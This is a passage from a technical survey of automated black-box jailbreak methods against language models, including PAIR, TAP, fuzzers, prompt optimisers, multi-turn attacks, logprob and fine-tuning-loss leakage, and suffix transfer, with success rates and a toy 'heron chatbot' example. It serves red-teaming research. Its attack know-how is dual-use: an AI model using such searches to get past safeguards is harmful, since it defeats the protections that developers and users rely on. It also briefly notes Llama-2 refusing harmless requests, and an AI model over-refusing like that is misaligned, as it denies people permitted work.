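Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which one language model attacks another. A round has four steps:

1. The attacker, whose instructions state the goal and give some examples, writes a prompt.
2. The target replies. It receives only this one prompt and none of the earlier rounds.
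3. A judge reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether the attack succeeded.
4. If it failed, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker's conversation, and the next round begins.

With each new prompt, the attacker model must also write a short assessment that compares the prompt with earlier ones and explains the change. This assessment guides the search in place of a gradient, but it is much less reliable because it is the attacker's guess about the target from a few replies, not a calculation from the target's weights.

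Suppose the target is the heron chatbot, and the judge checks whether the letters of "heron" appear in that order anywhere in the reply. In the first round, the attacker asks for the name of the tall grey bird that stands in ponds. The chatbot declines to name it but offers to describe it. The attacker can infer from this that the chatbot has probably recognised the bird, and that its instructions forbid the name but not the subject.

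In the second round the attacker accepts the offer and asks how the bird lives. The chatbot describes how it fishes and nests in treetop colonies, and says "this bird" throughout. So the chatbot avoids the word even when nobody has asked for it, but it has also mentioned the colonies, which might have a revealing name. In the third round the attacker asks what such a colony is called, and the chatbot answers "a heronry".

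The judge's verdicts were fail, fail and succeed, so the attacker couldn't have told the first two replies apart by verdict alone. PAIR's judge also gives only a yes or a no, so the attacker can learn how an attempt failed only from the text of the reply.

A conversation can also get stuck on an idea that won't work, so PAIR runs 30 separate conversations of up to three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries. Chao and colleagues tried longer conversations and found that success was most likely in the first or second round. In conversations of more than 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker began repeating itself.

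On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Vicuna, 73% with Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 and 48% with GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4% with Llama-2, 3% with one early Claude model and none with another. Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries for Vicuna and 24 for GPT-4. GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56% with Vicuna and 2% with Llama-2.

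PAIR's average query counts leave out failed attacks. On GPT-4, the attack failed on 52 requests. If each of those used all 90 queries, the experiment took about 121 queries per success rather than 24, which is still far below GCG's budget.

The choice of judge also affects these rates. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, and compared it with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 replies. It wrongly accepted 7% of the harmless replies and missed 47% of the harmful ones. A search that stops at the first accepted reply may judge up to 90 replies, so even a 7% false alarm rate could matter. But the search found no successes on the second Claude model, which suggests that this judge rarely mistakes plain refusals for successes. The risk is greater with replies that go along with the request but say nothing useful.

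### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

A PAIR conversation is a chain, with one new prompt in each round. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned the chain into a tree. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes four variations of every prompt kept from the previous round. Before any are sent to the target, an evaluator model discards those that no longer ask for the original goal. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10, and TAP keeps the ten best prompts, for up to ten rounds. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search over prompts, so it is related to HotFlip's search over altered news stories.

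After the heron chatbot's first refusal, for example, the attacker might write questions about the bird's diet, nests and call, and one about how deep a garden pond should be. The evaluator would discard the pond question. If the question about nests drew the most revealing reply, it would probably survive, and the next round would branch from it.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 requests. The table gives success rates and the average number of queries sent to the target.

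| Target | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

GPT-4 guided these searches and also judged which attacks had succeeded. When Chao and colleagues compared judges, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority more often than Llama Guard did, but it wrongly counted 16% of harmless replies as successful attacks. Mehrotra and colleagues also rated the replies by hand and report similar results.

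Branching and pruning off-topic prompts both raised the success rate, and pruning also reduced the number of queries. Without branching, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though the researchers ran the unbranched search 40 times per request to make up for its smaller number of queries. Without the off-topic check, success fell from 84% to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that success fell because off-topic prompts sometimes take all ten places for surviving prompts, pushing out every prompt that still pursues the goal.

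### Newer targets

These figures describe models from 2023 and 2024. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) reran both methods in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, with a limit of 25 queries per request. PAIR succeeded 61.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 28% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TAP succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-4o and 24.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TAP's rate on GPT-4o was far below the 94% in its own paper, and it no longer beat PAIR. The two papers used different requests, judges and query limits, so it is hard to say which difference explains the gap.

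Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues looked for a more general pattern in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They ran PAIR, TAP and two other methods on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The 29 targets included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training, because safety-trained models often refuse to take part.

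Success depended heavily on how capable the attacker was compared with the target. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the share of questions that a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If the attacker's share is $a$ and the target's is $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and their median curve predicts a success rate of

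$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.73\,\delta - 0.79)}}.$$

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62. Its predicted success rate is 31% against an equally capable target ($\delta = 0$) and 5% against a target that scores 0.85 ($\delta = -1.25$). Success means that at least one of up to 25 attempts worked, using the best of the four methods for each attacker-target pair.

Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their exam scores, so capability is not the whole explanation. Panfilov and colleagues think the models' safety training is the reason, and in Llama-2's case that training also made the model refuse some harmless requests. But if the general pattern holds, a low success rate for PAIR on a new model may only mean that the attacker model was too weak, and the rate could rise once a more capable open model is available to use as the attacker. The researchers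 also predict that human red teamers will become less effective as models overtake them in capability.

### Fuzzing and evolutionary search

Fuzzing is an older way to search without seeing inside the system. Since 1990, software testers have fed programs large numbers of random or altered inputs and watched for crashes. A modern fuzzer starts with a pool of inputs called seeds. It picks one, mutates it, runs the program on the result, and adds the mutant to the pool if it makes the program do something new. This is a form of evolutionary search, with the pool as the population.

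*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied fuzzing to chatbots. Its seeds were 77 templates that people had written and shared online, each with a gap for a question. Random changes to letters would turn a template into nonsense, so a language model makes the changes instead. It can write a new template in the same style, add an opening, shorten the text, rephrase it, or combine two templates, which is called crossover, by analogy with genetics. With the heron chatbot, if one template asks for an answer in the form of a crossword clue and another asks for a page from a bird guide, the combined template might ask for a bird guide with a crossword at the end.

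The fuzzer keeps a mutant if it succeeds and discards it otherwise. Unlike in PAIR, no model reads the failed replies to work out what went wrong, so the search gives information only about which templates tend to produce successful mutants.

Selection therefore matters a great deal. A fuzzer that always picks the best template so far will produce many relatives of one early success, while one that picks at random wastes queries on hopeless templates. One compromise is the upper confidence bound, which gives each template the score

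$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the template's average reward, $n$ the number of times the fuzzer has picked it, $N$ the total number of rounds, and $c$ a constant that controls how much the fuzzer explores. Suppose that $N$ is 100 and $c$ is 0.5. A template with an average reward of 0.6 after 20 picks scores 0.93, and one with an average of 0.3 after a single pick scores 1.37. The fuzzer picks the weaker template because it has hardly tried it.

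Yu and colleagues found that even this rule concentrated too much on a few families of templates. Their rule arranges the templates in a tree, with each mutant below its parent. It sometimes stops partway down the tree to reuse an older template, and it reduces the reward for long lines of descent. On Llama-2, the best single template found with this rule worked for 60% of questions, compared with 55% under the upper confidence bound, 37% under random selection, and 20% for the best human-written template.

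The quality of the seeds mattered even more. On Llama-2, none of the 77 human-written templates worked for 46 of the 100 test questions. Starting from the five best templates, the fuzzer succeeded on all 46, with an average of 22 queries each. Starting only from templates that had never worked on Llama-2, it succeeded on 21, with an average of 359 queries. But the researchers had identified the five best by trying all 77 templates on all 100 questions, which took 7,700 queries. Spread over the 46 questions, that adds 167 queries to each and raises the average to about 190. Starting from all 77 templates without ranking them, the fuzzer succeeded on 43 questions, with an average of 178 queries.

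Yu and colleagues say that GPTFuzzer's mutants often resemble the seeds and that the method struggles to find new kinds of attack. It also works poorly on newer models. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts made with GPTFuzzer succeeded on 5.5% of attempts with GPT-4o and 0.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That test used a ready-made set of prompts, which is easier to resist than a new search. But when Chen and colleagues ran a new search with 25 queries per request, the fuzzer still reached only 5% and 3% on the same two models.

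Later fuzzers are designed to waste fewer queries. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) adds a mutation in which a language model compares a template with its successful descendant, works out what changed, and makes the same change to another template. Diao and colleagues save queries by training a verifier to predict how many of six small models would answer a prompt harmfully, so that the search can discard weak prompts without running those models.

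Chen and colleagues direct mutations to the words that contribute most to a refusal. If someone asks the heron chatbot, "On my walk this morning, what was the name of the grey bird by the pond?", the refusal probably depends on "name" and "grey bird", so rewriting "on my walk this morning" would waste a query. Their fuzzer, TriageFuzz, estimates how much each token contributes to a refusal using a surrogate model, which is an open model that the attacker runs locally. An attacker model then rewrites mainly the parts of the prompt that contribute most.

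The surrogate also ranks failed prompts, which GPTFuzzer does not do, to determine which get more attempts. It gives prompt $i$ a refusal score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the prompt's share of the next batch of mutants is proportional to $e^{-s_i/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ favours low scores more strongly. With $\tau = 0.3$ and only two prompts, one scoring 0.3 and the other 0.9, the prompt that scores 0.3 would get about seven of the next eight mutants.

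With 25 queries per request, TriageFuzz succeeded on 88% to 96% of requests across six open models, while the best competing method on each model succeeded on 48.5% to 81.5%. When the researchers chose the parts to rewrite at random, the success rate rose more slowly with additional queries. The open targets were fairly small and dated from 2024 or earlier, and an automatic classifier determined which attempts succeeded. The search also needs the surrogate's weights, so only the target is treated as a black box.

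### Prompt optimisers as attackers

Many developers already have software that can run this kind of search. A prompt optimiser takes a task and a score, and rewrites a model's instructions until the score improves. It works the same way when the score rewards dangerous answers instead of correct ones.

*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, a March 2026 paper from a student workshop at the computational linguistics conference EACL, tested this with three optimisers from DSPy, an open-source toolkit. The optimisers started from a system prompt that told the model always to answer the question, and optimised it on 150 requests from two public collections. The judge was GPT-5.1. The table gives the average danger scores, from 0 to 1.

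| Target | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, went from almost always safe to mostly dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 0.65 with the starting prompt, so the search contributed little to its final score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet remained the safest of the four, though its score rose more than sevenfold.

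An average score of 0.35 could mean that about a third of the replies were fully dangerous, or that nearly all of them were borderline, so these averages are not success rates. The researchers checked 25 of the judge's scores by hand and agreed with them. SIMBA did best on every target, but the three optimisers ran with different settings and had no common query budget, so the results don't show which is the strongest attacker.

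The search also requires control of the system prompt, which developers who build a product on a model have but users of the finished chatbot usually don't. The results are therefore most relevant to what a malicious or careless developer could do.

### Searching for a conversation

In all the methods so far, the target answers each prompt without the earlier ones in its context. This is true even of PAIR, whose attacker keeps a long conversation history. In a multi-turn search, the target's context includes the earlier turns, and the attacker looks for a whole conversation that ends with the target failing.

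If $u_t$ is the attacker's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ the reply, then

$$r_t \sim M(u_1, r_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, u_t).$$

Each reply depends on everything before it, including the target's own earlier replies. With 50 possible messages at each of five turns, there are $50^5$, or about 310 million, sequences of attacker messages. The attacker usually can't fix the sequence in advance, because the replies are partly random and a good third message depends on the second reply. So the search has to find a rule for choosing the next message based on the conversation so far.

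Over several turns, it also becomes harder to tell which messages made the attack work. Suppose the heron chatbot says the word at turn five, after some talk about wetlands, a question about nests, a compliment and a request for a summary. The compliment may have had no effect. If the search rewards all five messages equally, it will keep using compliments. If it rewards only the last one, it may start asking for a summary at turn one, which would fail.

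Some methods therefore score the conversation as it proceeds. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe several earlier ones in *AMT-X*. Crescendo moves gradually from general questions to specific ones and backtracks when a judge detects a refusal. ActorAttack plans several routes to the goal in advance and softens a question that the target rejects. Their own method, AMT-X, divides the conversation into phases, each with its own aim and turn limit. A separate model rates every reply for refusal, cooperation and how much it discloses, and those ratings determine when the next phase begins.

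Shen and colleagues tested AMT-X on six frontier models with seven goals each. Between 97.6% and 100% of attacks succeeded when one important element of a harmful answer was enough to count, compared with 66.7% to 78.6% when the answer had to be complete, real and detailed enough to act on. With 42 combinations of model and goal, a single attack changes the rate by 2.4 points, but the definition of success still makes a large difference.

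The phases also provide a rough way to assign credit for the attack's success. When the researchers stopped the attack after the early phases, the success rate by the looser standard was between 29% and 36%, compared with 97.6% for the full sequence. The later phases were therefore needed to reach the higher rate, but the experiment doesn't show which of their messages raised it.

Conversations also use up the query budget faster, since a five-turn attempt uses five queries. Panfilov and colleagues found that, with equal numbers of queries, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP but better on the more robust targets. They suspect that Crescendo's strong original results owed much to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker.

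### What the attacker already knows

Papers on these methods often emphasise how little they require. Mehrotra and colleagues, for instance, say that TAP needs no knowledge of the target's parameters. That is true, but the attacker is itself a language model, trained on a great deal of text about persuasion and probably also about chatbots and how people have misled them.

PAIR's early successes show how much the attacker's training and instructions matter. The attacker writes its first prompt in a conversation before the target has replied, so any success at that point comes from its training and instructions rather than from feedback. When Chao and colleagues removed the example attacks from those instructions, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%. Removing the written assessments, which are meant to turn feedback into better prompts, lowered it only to 87%.

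The judge's feedback may contribute even less. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and a range of judges. Better judges were better at picking out the most promising prompt, but the chance that at least one of 25 prompts succeeded hardly changed. This suggests that the score adds little to the target's replies, which the attackers could still read. It doesn't show that feedback in general is useless.

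Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success correlated most strongly with its exam scores in social sciences such as psychology, and less with its scores in science and engineering. They suggest that persuasion may be the skill behind this, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion directly, and capable models tend to do well in every subject.

GPTFuzzer relies on prior knowledge in a different way, since its seeds are templates that people had already found useful against chatbots. Other researchers train the attacker model itself on successful attacks. In each case, the number of queries sent to the target does not account for this prior knowledge.

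A black-box result depends on the attacker model as much as on the target. In Chao and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna on 88% of requests when the open model Mixtral was the attacker, 78% when Vicuna attacked itself, and 69% when GPT-3.5 was the attacker. GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three by the researchers' figures, but it had the most safety training, which may have limited the attacks it would write.

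## What feedback lies between the weights and the replies?

An attacker who can't download a model may still learn more about it than an ordinary user would. Some companies return token probabilities with each reply, and some have reported training losses to customers. The attacker can also ask the target to compare two inputs. White-box and black-box access are therefore opposite ends of a scale based on how much each query reveals. The table shows this scale for an attacker trying out questions on the heron chatbot.

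| Feedback | What one query reveals |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The probability of "heron", and an estimate of how every possible token swap would change it |
| Token probabilities | The probability of "heron" after this question |
| Comparison | Which of two questions the target thinks is more likely to draw out the word |
| Full text | A description of the bird that leaves out its name |
| Yes or no | Whether the reply contained the word |

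This order is approximate. A full reply contains much more text than a comparison, but most of it is irrelevant to how close the chatbot came to the forbidden word. A comparison is also text, so the attacker needs no special access to get one.

### What a probability is worth

Suppose a small change to the question raises the chance of "heron" from 0.1% to 0.2%. An attacker who can see exact token probabilities needs only one query to detect that the loss has fallen from 6.9 to 6.2, and so keeps the change.

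An attacker who sees only text has to send both versions many times and count the herons. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities, the number of replies needed for each version is about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the change makes no difference, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, $n$ is about 23,500 replies per question, or 47,000 in total. The attacker would then expect about 24 herons from the old question and 47 from the new one. With 1,000 replies each, the expected counts would be one and two, a difference that could easily be luck.

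GCG tests 512 candidates at every step. Testing them by counting, to the same standard, would take about 12 million replies per step.

Counting successes requires fewer replies as the attack gets closer to working. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% takes about 200 replies to each version. An attacker who relies on counting therefore has the least guidance at the start, when the target almost never fails. A yes or no carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.011 bits on average if the answer is yes once in a thousand times. PAIR avoids this problem by using a model to look for clues in the refusals instead of counting successes.

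### Scores and decisions in image attacks

Researchers attacking image classifiers faced the same problem years earlier. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) sorted attacks by the information they use. Gradient-based attacks need the gradient, score-based attacks need the classifier's probabilities, and decision-based attacks need only the final label.

Two score-based methods use the probabilities in different ways. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the gradient by moving one pixel value slightly up and down and comparing the scores. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes square patches at random positions and keeps the changes that help the attack. The Boundary Attack (Brendel and colleagues), a decision-based method, starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original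 in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the right label.

A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. ZOO needs two evaluations to estimate the gradient for each value, so one complete estimate would take 536,406 evaluations. ZOO therefore updates only a few values at a time. An attacker with the weights gets the exact gradient from one forward and one backward pass.

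More information doesn't always make an attack stronger. On standard benchmarks, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, could beat gradient-based attacks that had full access to the classifier. Some defences distort the gradient without making the classifier much harder to fool, and this distortion doesn't affect gradient-free methods.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how much three levels of feedback help an attacker by attacking the same classifier with each. In every attack, they tried to make the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 5% of its range.

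| Feedback | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Ilyas and colleagues' attack on an image classifier needed about four times as many queries when the classifier returned only its top probability instead of all of them. When it returned only a label, the attack needed 54 times as many queries again. To replace the missing probability, they added random noise to the image many times and counted how often the classifier still returned the target label.

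*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that automated search with one bit of feedback per query has also succeeded against the deployed safeguards of language models. In one case, the search used 660,000 queries and cost about $330. However, such a large number of flagged queries is detectable.

### Random search on chatbots

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) applied random search, a score-based method, to chatbots. To attack the heron chatbot, the attacker would add 25 tokens to the question, then try replacing a few neighbouring ones at random up to 10,000 times, keeping each replacement that raises the probability of "heron". This requires neither a gradient nor a second language model.

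The researchers combined the search with handwritten text and tested it on 50 harmful requests. By GPT-4's judgement, the combination succeeded on every request against a range of models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3 8B. The search's share of the credit varied a great deal:

- On GPT-3.5, the handwritten text succeeded every time without any search.
- On GPT-4o, text written for that model succeeded on 72% of requests, and the search brought this to 100%.
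- On Llama-2 7B, the text alone never worked. Adding the search raised the rate to 50%, and starting the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%.

OpenAI's interface returned probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If the token the attacker wants, such as "heron", is not among them, the search gets no probability for it. Andriushchenko and colleagues considered this a minor obstacle, because an attacker can usually word the prompt so that the token appears in the top 20.

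Noise was a bigger problem. GPT-4 Turbo returned varying probabilities when sent the same query 1,000 times, even with the settings that should remove randomness. A single query therefore reveals a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% only if the noise is smaller than the rise. Otherwise the search will sometimes keep a useless change because noise raised its reading.

### Which providers return probabilities in 2026

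Search that uses token probabilities now works on fewer commercial models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, each a particular model from a particular provider, 164 (23%) returned token probabilities.

Google announced token probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 and told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box" (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them but that Google withdrew them from 3.0 Pro onwards. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer, J_Kvt, reported that they were also missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash and asked Google whether this was a bug or a decision.

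At OpenAI, access to token probabilities depends on whether the model reasons, that is, writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models don't support token probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got them from GPT-5.1 by switching reasoning off.

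The table combines these reports with the documented limits that *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) collected.

| Provider | Most tokens listed per position | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | None returned for GPT-5 models while they reason |
| Google | 20 | Withdrawn from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards |
| DeepSeek | 20 | Some reasoning models may not support it |
| xAI | 8 (through OpenRouter) | – |
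| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | Only some model families |
| Anthropic | None | Claude has never returned them |

Documentation can be misleading here, since Google's still gave a limit of 20 in May 2026, when its newest models returned nothing.

Reasoning would make output probabilities a weaker signal even if providers returned them. The chance that the final answer contains "heron" depends on the reasoning steps the model has just written, which differ from one run to the next. One query would give the probability after only one chain of reasoning, so the attacker would have to average over many queries.

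### Losses from a fine-tuning service

A company can withhold token probabilities and still reveal something close to them through fine-tuning. Several companies let customers fine-tune a closed model by supplying example inputs and the outputs they should produce. The company trains a copy of the model on these examples and reports the loss so that customers can see whether training is going well. This is typically the same loss that GCG is designed to lower, so customers can choose examples to learn how likely the model is to give a particular output to a particular input.

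Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, showed that the losses from Google's service were noisy but good enough to guide a search. Their prompt injections succeeded on 65% to 82% of a public benchmark, depending on the Gemini model. They disclosed the attack to Google in November 2024. In April 2025, Google restricted the settings so that customers could no longer match the reported losses to individual inputs.

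The restriction makes it harder for honest customers, who use the same settings, to train their models well. Labunets and colleagues think the conflict is hard to avoid, because a report detailed enough to help a developer will tend to help an attacker too.

### Asking the target to compare

When a target returns only text, red teamers can still guide the search by asking the target which of two inputs is closer to the goal, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*.

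They first tried asking a model to rate its own confidence. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, whose real probabilities they could see, and gradually altered a picture of a dog so that the model became less sure it contained one. At each step they also asked the model for a rating from 1 to 100. Nearly all the answers were 0, 5 or 95. A search can't use such ratings because they don't change when a patch makes the dog slightly harder to recognise.

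Comparisons worked better. When the researchers showed the model two versions of the picture and asked whether the second was less likely to contain a dog, its answers followed the real probabilities fairly well. It wrongly preferred the new version only when the two were close. More often it rejected a better version, which slows the search but doesn't send it in the wrong direction.

The full method is a simple hill climb:

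1. Make a random change to the current input. For images this is a square patch, as in Square Attack, and for text it is a few tokens in a suffix.
2. Ask the target to compare the old version with the new one.
3. Keep the new version if the target picks it, and repeat.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 57 photographs that every target had recognised, with up to 1,000 queries for each. The table compares it with the same kind of search guided by token probabilities, for targets that return them. Each figure is the percentage of photographs on which the target stopped recognising the object.

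| Target | Comparisons | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 5.3 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.0 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1 | – |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3 | – |

Token probabilities were much more useful than comparisons on most targets except, oddly, Llama 3.2 90B. But comparisons worked to some extent on every model, including those that return no probabilities.

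Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack, and the three Qwen models fit that pattern. In the second column, where the attack used token probabilities, the largest Qwen model was harder to fool than the smaller ones, so the pattern probably arose because the larger models were better at answering the comparison. The smallest always picked the first picture, even when the researchers swapped the two. The pattern is less clear elsewhere. GPT-5 mini resisted the attack better than GPT-4o mini, and Claude Haiku 3.5 was more vulnerable than both larger Claude models.

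For text, attacks guided by comparisons came much closer to matching those guided by token probabilities. On 56 prompt injection tests against GPT-4o, the success rate was 23.2% before any search, 75.0% with comparisons and 76.8% with token probabilities. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, which returns no probabilities, comparisons raised the rate from 26.8% to 62.5%. On 50 harmful requests, with up to 200 queries each, attacks using comparisons succeeded at least 98% of the time on five of six models and 40% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.

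I would be careful about how much of this to credit to the comparisons.

 

The searches on GPT-4.1 mini took an average of only five queries, so they could accept very few changes. The handwritten starting text already worked on 28% of requests, and some of the gain may come from trying several random suffixes. The starting text mattered on Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, where success fell from 100% to 78% when the search began from a random suffix.

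The results for token probabilities don't always isolate the effect of the feedback either. On GPT-4.1 mini, the search using comparisons reached 98% and the one using token probabilities only 56%. The second search tried to make an agreeable opening more likely, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this objective triggered the model's defences. If so, the difference comes from the objective as well as the feedback.

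A comparison is also only the target's judgment about itself, whereas a token probability is a measurement. Unreliable judgments can still be very useful. Suppose the heron chatbot picks the better of two questions 70% of the time. If its errors were independent, the majority of five answers would be right 84% of the time, while detecting a small difference by counting replies could take 47,000 of them. But the errors may not be independent, as results from the smallest Qwen model show, and repeating the question doesn't correct a constant bias.

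The target can also decline to answer. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to compare jailbreak prompts, so the search had no feedback to guide it. Zhang and colleagues suggest training other models to refuse these comparisons and watching for long runs of nearly identical queries.

### Three labels for one method

Published labels are a poor guide to which feedback an attack needs. AutoDAN, for example, evolves handwritten prompts with a genetic algorithm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list it as grey-box in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, while Huang and colleagues list it as black-box.

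The original paper, *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), uses a third label, describing its main tests as white-box because they were run on open models. The method doesn't use gradients, but it does need token probabilities, because it ranks each prompt by the log probability that the target will begin its reply with a chosen text. Grey-box is therefore the most accurate of the three labels.

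AutoDAN is harder to run than even that label suggests. It needs the probability of every token in a fixed opening to score it, and an interface that lists only the 20 most likely tokens may leave one out. Liu and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 with prompts they had found using Llama-2.

The definitions vary as much as the terms. Li and colleagues describe a grey-box attacker as one who can observe the model's responses or behaviour, which would include anyone with a chatbot account. Ilyas and colleagues classify an attacker as black-box even when the attacker receives every label's probability. The ZOO paper warned in 2017 that the meaning of "black-box" varied, and it used "no-box" for an attacker who can't query the target.

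Brendel and colleagues avoided the problem by naming the information itself, and Andriushchenko and colleagues did much the same by listing their access to each chatbot as "full", "logprobs" or "tokens". They listed Claude under "tokens". AutoDAN needs more than that, so it could not run on Claude directly, even though a table of black-box attacks might include it.

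## Do attacks found on one model work on another?

Some attacks transfer, meaning that an input found on one model also succeeds against another. This is why Liu and colleagues could search for prompts on Llama-2 and then use them on GPT-3.5. If transfer were reliable, keeping a model's weights secret would give it little protection. An attacker could download an open model, use its gradients to search for an attack for as long as necessary, and then send the result to the closed model. The company running the closed model would see one strange message instead of hundreds of thousands of queries.

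People also talk about transfer when something other than the input carries over. Suppose an attacker has made the heron chatbot say the word by asking what a treetop colony of these birds is called. A second chatbot has the same instruction but runs on a different model. The attacker could reuse any of three things:

- **The input.** The attacker sends exactly the same question.
- **The strategy.** The attacker asks, in new words, for some other term that contains the name of the bird.
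- **The search algorithm.** The attacker runs PAIR again from the beginning on the second chatbot.

Only reusing the input avoids further work, because running the algorithm again uses a full query budget. A new run may also succeed even if the two models share no weakness.

### Searching on several models at once

A suffix that GCG finds on one model may depend on quirks of that model. To find suffixes that work more widely, Zou and colleagues extended GCG's sum of losses over several requests to cover several models as well:

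$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{m} \sum_{j} \log p_m(t_j \mid x_j, s).$$

Here $s$ is the suffix, $p_m$ gives the probabilities from model $m$, $x_j$ is a request, and $t_j$ is the start of a reply that agrees to it. Suppose one suffix has a loss of 1 on the first model and 7 on the second, and another has a loss of 3 on both. A search on the first model alone would keep the first suffix, but a joint search would keep the second, because its total loss is 6 instead of 8. People search jointly in the hope that a suffix that works on several models exploits something that other models share too.

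Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes using 25 requests and two sizes of Vicuna, and ran the search twice from different random starts. A third run added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to closed models. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
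| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

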